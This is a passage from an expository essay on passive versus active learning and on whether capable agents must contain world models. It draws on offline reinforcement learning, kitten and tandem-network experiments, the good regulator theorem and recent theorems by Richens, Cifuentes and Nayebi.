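The curse disappears if a simulator can start the lock at any stage, because the number of samples needed is then polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the effective length of a run. The curse is also mild if runs are short, since a lock with three stages opens on average in one random run out of eight. Xiao and colleagues warn that published tests of learning from fixed data may overstate how well it works, because nearly all the promising results use data collected by a noisy version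 of a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem doesn't cover records made by people who were learning as they went. The record of the experimenter's 31 runs would contain everything she found out about the lock, so a passive learner could read the combination and the rewards from it. In practice, though, learners given the same data do not always learn equally well.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with ten pairs of kittens. They reared most of the kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a small carousel with patterned walls. One kitten in each pair walked around. The other sat in a gondola, and a system of bars made it move in the same way as the first, so both saw similar things.

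The active kittens learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passive kittens did neither until they had spent about two days moving freely in the light. Hein later wrote in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* that kittens can't learn to guide their paws by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight.

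The two kittens saw similar images, but the passive one had no direct information about the movements the active one was about to make, and its own leg movements didn't change what it saw. Its failure is good evidence that images alone didn't teach it how sight relates to movement, but little evidence about what an observer could learn from seeing both actions and their results. Richard Walk and his co-authors reported in the 1980s that dark-reared kittens could develop depth perception without walking if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Lack of attention may therefore explain part of the original result.

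### Networks trained in tandem

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the idea with pairs of neural networks and gave both the full record. Each network estimated the future reward of every possible action in an Atari video game. The active network played the game, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The passive network had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. It played only when the researchers tested it.

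Across 57 games, the passive networks generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active networks they were paired with. Within a pair, the networks' outputs tended to match for the actions that the active one usually took, and matched less well for other actions. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

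Small errors in a network's estimates can have a large effect on what it does. Suppose there are 18 possible actions. The usual one is worth 0.9, and the network estimates its value exactly. The other 17 are worth 0.5, but the network's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 0.9, so the chance that at least one does is about 32%. The network will then choose a bad action in about a third of situations, even though its estimates are exact for the action that makes up most of the recorded data. An active network makes such mistakes too, but it tries the overrated action and corrects its estimate from the result.

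Ostrovski and colleagues considered three causes. One was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimates of later rewards as targets for its earlier estimates, so errors can compound. To test this, they trained the passive network on targets computed by the active one. Its estimates were no longer too high, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore worsens the problem but is not its main cause.

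They attribute the failure mainly to the other two causes together: the record contains too few examples of some actions, and the network generalises wrongly to them. They varied both:

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| Active network takes more random actions | Performs closer to the active network |
| The game itself is more random | Little difference |
| Passive network learns from a larger store of past data | Falls behind more slowly |
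| Passive network trains more on the same data | Performs worse |
| Both networks are wider | Smaller gap |
| Both networks have more layers | Larger gap |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Half of its data come from its own play | No gap |

In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers copied a trained network, so both copies began with identical weights. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the results. In all but the easiest games, the passive copy soon played much worse than it had at the start. This also happened when it learned only to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action. It predicted the recorded rewards well, but its estimates for unusual actions were poor, and it used those estimates to choose its actions when it played.

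These experiments test whether a network can act well, and a network tested only on predicting the record would have passed. They also cover only one family of learning methods. Ostrovski and colleagues note that networks in earlier work learned well from a fixed record of 200 million steps, whereas their own normally drew on the latest million. They suspect that the size of the record explains the difference, so their conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed body of data remains unproven.

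In 2024 Zhixuan Lin and co-authors found a similar problem among networks that all act. They trained groups of networks that explored separately and pooled their data. Individual members often did worse than a network trained alone, even though the pooled data were more varied. They traced this mainly to the small share of the data that each member had generated itself.

### People who watch other people's experiments

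Samiei and colleagues found a related effect in people. Those who chose their own tests did better than those who watched the same tests. Earlier studies suggest reasons for the difference.

David Lagnado and Steven Sloman (2004) asked people to work out the order of causes in a simple chain. Those who intervened chose the right diagram of the chain more often than those who only observed, and differences in the information available to the two groups did not explain the advantage. It seemed to come largely from timing, because people who have just changed something can assume that whatever changes next is an effect. An observer could use the same cue if the record showed when each intervention and each change occurred.

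David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir (2006) compared people who chose their own interventions, people who watched somebody else's, and people who had to carry out interventions they hadn't chosen. Those who chose their own learned best, so carrying out interventions was not enough by itself. Observers were at less of a disadvantage when the reasons behind the sequence of interventions were easier to follow. They may therefore have learned less partly because they didn't know what question each test was meant to answer, which is information a good laboratory notebook could supply.

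### What a large and varied record can replace

The experimenter's advantages come from different sources, and a larger record makes up for some of them better than others. Being able to choose informative data mostly saves time. For the lock that shows its progress, the experimenter needed 31 runs, while learning from random presses took 3.4 million. With 60 stages, no practical record of random presses would be long enough. Records made by people who already knew where to look can remove this disadvantage entirely.

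An experimenter also gets data about the consequences of its own mistakes. A record contains such data only if it happens to cover the situations those mistakes lead to, and nobody knows in advance which mistakes a learner will make. Variety in the record helps, as the random actions in the tandem experiments did, but a moderate amount of the learner's own experience may achieve as much with far less data. A learner that only forecasts other people's actions and their results needs this experience less, because its errors don't affect what it sees next.

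More data of the same kind can't replace the experimenter's ability to break confounding. The machine that preserves the bit and the one whose Hold button always sets it to 1 can produce identical-looking records if their operators choose buttons differently. If the machine preserves the bit, an experimenter who starts it afresh and presses Hold without seeing the bit gains about 0.74 bits of evidence each time, and nine trials give odds of about 100 to 1. A passive observer gains nothing from a record of any length, unless it also shows why the operator pressed each button or includes presses that somebody chose without seeing the bit.

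## Whether competent action requires a world model

A system can also show what it knows by getting things done. Some researchers think that achieving varied goals requires a world model more than accurate prediction does, because the agent has to know what each of its actions would do. Others think an agent can often manage without a model, since it can look at the world whenever it needs to know something.

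### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove that control requires a model in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means giving it the lowest possible entropy.

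If the regulator chooses at random in some state between two responses that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always giving one of them. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state, and the simplest optimal regulator also gives a single response in each state. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the conclusion that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy.

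The paper's title claims more than this. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy can ignore the state. Suppose the two-button machine had a third button that disconnected the lamp. An operator who always pressed it would be a perfect regulator, since the lamp would stay dark and the entropy would stay at zero, but her response would not depend on the hidden bit.

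### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. His robots, built from layers of simple connections between sensors and motors, moved around rooms and avoided obstacles without a central map. According to Richens and colleagues, the success of agents that learn many tasks without an explicit world model has largely supported his view, although there is growing evidence that such agents learn implicit world models.

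The two-button machine supports Brooks's argument well. Suppose an operator wants the lamp lit, and the lamp shows its last reading until the next press. She could press Hold whenever it is lit and Reset whenever it is dark. This rule requires no memory and would keep the lamp lit 82% of the time. She could do better by tracking $d$, the number of lit readings minus the number of dark ones, and pressing Hold only while $d$ is above zero.

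| What the operator uses | Long-run share of presses that light the lamp |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always presses Reset) | 0.50 |
| The lamp's current reading | 0.82 |
| A count of $d$ that stops at 2 | 0.89 |
| The full count $d$ | 0.90 |

A perfect predictor of this machine has to distinguish infinitely many values of $d$, but for this one goal, a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 is almost as good as the full count.

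### Two repairs

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth changed the regulator's task. His regulator receives partial information about a system and must summarise that information before learning which of many goals to pursue. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best response is equivalent to the belief state.

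Suppose an operator watches the two-button machine and writes a note, and someone then offers her a bet on the next Hold. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only has to record whether she has seen more lit or dark readings. If the bet can be at any odds, the note has to determine $b$, the probability that the bit is 1. Wentworth's repair rules out trivial regulators by adding goals, so it doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal.

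Virgo and colleagues keep the single goal and change the meaning of "model". They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which joint states are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves after entering it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, although the agent may forget information.

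A thermostat might heat a room to 22 degrees and then stay off until the room cools to 19, with the temperature changing by one degree per step. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees while it is heating, and at 20, 21 or 22 while it is off.

This theorem covers every good regulator, but it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who chose the goal and the interpretation. Brooks could accept all of this, since it requires nothing inside his robots beyond the connections he built into them.

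### How goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that an agent which succeeds at enough goals must have learned how its world works. Their world has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ never change, and the agent sees the state at every step. They define a world model as an approximation to these probabilities.

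A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also be several such sequences joined by "or", and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest one. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ must achieve every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible agent's probability of success. If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

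The proof shows how to recover a transition probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the bit in the two-button machine is visible, and we want to know how often Reset turns a 0 into a 1. We tell the agent that there will be 50 tries, each a press of Reset when the bit is 0, and offer it two ways to succeed:

- press Hold first, and then get a 1 on at most $k$ of the tries; or
- press Reset first, and then get a 1 on more than $k$ of them.

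The first press only commits the agent to one alternative and doesn't count as a try. If $k$ is 10, a good agent presses Reset, because more than ten 1s are very likely. If $k$ is 40, it presses Hold. A perfect agent switches at $k = 25$, the median number of 1s, and $25/50$ is the true probability, 0.5. We can learn this probability from the agent's first press for each $k$, without looking inside the agent or watching the machine.

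An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative, but only when the two are nearly equally good. At $k = 24$ the chances of success are 0.44 and 0.56. That gap is too large for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ to choose the worse one, so it still switches at exactly 25. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which gives estimates between 0.46 and 0.54.

Each try requires two sub-goals and the first press adds one, so 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. In general, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

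$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ the bound is:

| Depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

The bound is loose in the example because the proof uses an inequality that must hold in every case. The right-hand column shows that even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have accurate probabilities if it does that well on deep enough goals.

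Rare events are an exception. If $P = 0.01$, the bound at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

### Immediate goals, and a test of the method

A companion to the theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve at the next step. The choices of such an agent put no limits on any single transition probability. For example, when the visible bit is 0 and the goal is to make it 1, the agent presses Reset because Hold never works. It would do the same if Reset worked once in a hundred presses. Its choice shows only that Reset is at least as likely to work as Hold, not how likely either is to work.

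A next-output predictor also predicts only one step ahead, but log loss penalises it for every wrong probability, so a short horizon does not by itself make a model unnecessary. An agent choosing between two actions needs to know only which is better, not the exact probabilities. The proof recovers those probabilities by using deep goals that involve counting successes over many tries.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. With the deepest goals they tested, they recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.155 from the agents with the least training and 0.031 from those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still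 worked because average performance was good.

The experiment is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because its agents were built to learn a model and plan with it. It shows that researchers can recover a model from such an agent's choices, but it can't show whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions. The new proof requires an agent that acts at random to have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also somewhat larger than the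 original. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is 0.121 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1,001.

The extension to hidden states is odder, because the goals still refer to the world's true states, which the agent can't see. In the two-button machine, someone who could see the bit would count how often Reset turned a 0 into a 1. The agent would choose its first press based on which alternative was more likely, then press buttons at random until the tries were over. It would have to know the odds of Reset, but it would never have to track the bit, and it might succeed without finding out that it had.

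Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals while knowing nothing about the transitions between states. Similarly, goals about the lamp alone could not distinguish the two-button machine from the version with a counter in place of the bit, because the two are observationally equivalent.

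*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to showing that an agent must track hidden state. Its goals are bets on future observations, and the agent only has to do well on average. Suppose the operator's memory doesn't distinguish $d = 1$ from $d = -1$, and she bets at even odds on whether the next Hold will light the lamp. If the two values are equally common, she wins half of her bets, but she could win 82% if she could tell the values apart. Nayebi proves that any agent does worse than it could in this way if its memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

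Even-odds bets may not reveal everything. On a single Hold, the best bet is the same at $d = 1$ as at $d = 2$. A bet on the next six Holds distinguishes the two, because the chance that all six light the lamp is 0.48 at $d = 1$ and 0.52 at $d = 2$. But Nayebi constructs pairs of worlds in which the best even-odds bet after a certain history is the same in both worlds, however long the bet, although the probabilities differ.

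The remedy is to let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers to bet on a lit lamp over eight of them at $d = 1$ and over nine at $d = 2$. These counts give estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 for true probabilities of 0.82 and 0.89. The agent has to look only one press ahead to make these choices, so its need for the probabilities comes from the range of odds.

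### Agents that adapt to changed circumstances

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough family of interventions (changes to its environment).

Richens and colleagues explain that coping with changes to the world requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanging one. In the earlier example, two lamps, A and B, match 80% of the time. Suppose that pressing a button runs their circuit once. An agent whose goals are to reach various combinations of lit and dark lamps needs to know the probability of each combination, but not which lamp controls the other. An agent that has to cope when somebody jams A on must also know whether A controls B or B controls A.

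Even this doesn't show that the agent ran experiments, because the theorems describe what it must know but not how it learned it. They do imply that the limits on what an agent can learn passively also limit how competent passive learning can make it. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need to learn some things during use wherever nobody can model the world accurately in advance.

### Having a model and using it

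Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An engineer who knew the two-button machine could write a list of the right first press for each $k$ from 0 to 50: Reset if $k$ is below 25, otherwise Hold. Anyone with the list would make the right first press every time, and we could recover the probability of 0.5 from their choices. Yet they might not know how likely Reset was to produce three 1s in a row.

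Defenders can reply that a general agent has to handle far more than 51 goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no practical list could cover them all. A system of feasible size would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument is a good reason to expect a usable model in a truly general agent, but it goes beyond the theorem. Cifuentes also shows that for some deterministic agents, the probabilities can be recovered from a small family of goals, each with only two alternatives, and a list could cover that family.

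*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that these proofs also rely on someone telling the agent its task and recovering the model by changing that task. An agent that has to infer its situation from its own experience must hold the relevant information in memory, and proving this requires a separate argument. Researchers could test whether a trained agent uses a model by altering its internal estimate of one transition and checking whether its choices change across many goals. They have run similar tests on the beliefs inside trained predictors.

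The other weakness is the range of goals. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and co-authors described what an agent with fewer goals needs, under the name "value equivalence". A planning agent rates an action partly by the average value of the states it may lead to,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v(s')$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they predict the same immediate rewards and the same averages. The agent can then plan equally well with either, even if one of them is wrong about the world.

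Suppose pressing a button turns a light red, blue or green with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent values blue and green equally. A model with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is wrong about the light but gives the press the correct expected value. If the agent acquires a second goal for which blue is better than green, the model gets the value of the press wrong for that goal. Two suitably different value functions determine all the probabilities for three colours, and $S$ states require $S - 1$ such functions. In practice, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plans with a learned model that was trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not what the board or screen would look like.

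So the argument that competent action requires a world model gets stronger as an agent's goals become more varied, and Brooks's view is most plausible for machines with a few fixed goals. Nayebi makes the same point about tests, arguing that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction if none of its goals depends on it.

### What prediction and action each demand

Some tasks require an agent to distinguish the same predictive states as a perfect predictor. One is choosing well among bets at all odds on every future output under every sequence of actions. Kim notes that an exact belief state would be enough for both prediction and action. When the whole state is visible, neither the agent nor the predictor needs to remember the past to know the state, so they only have to learn the effects of actions.

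Prediction requires more knowledge than action does when the world contains details that don't matter to the agent. If the two-button machine had a second lamp that repeated a fixed pattern every thousand presses, a perfect predictor would have to track the lamp's place in the pattern. An operator who only wanted the first lamp lit could ignore the second, and she also wouldn't need most values of $d$.

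Acting competently requires more knowledge than predicting when the record covers few of the available actions. The predictor trained only on Resets had the lowest possible log loss without knowing what Hold does. An agent that has to keep the lamp lit needs to know at least that Hold is worth pressing when the lamp is lit. If it must also bet on long runs of Holds at various odds, it needs to know the probabilities.
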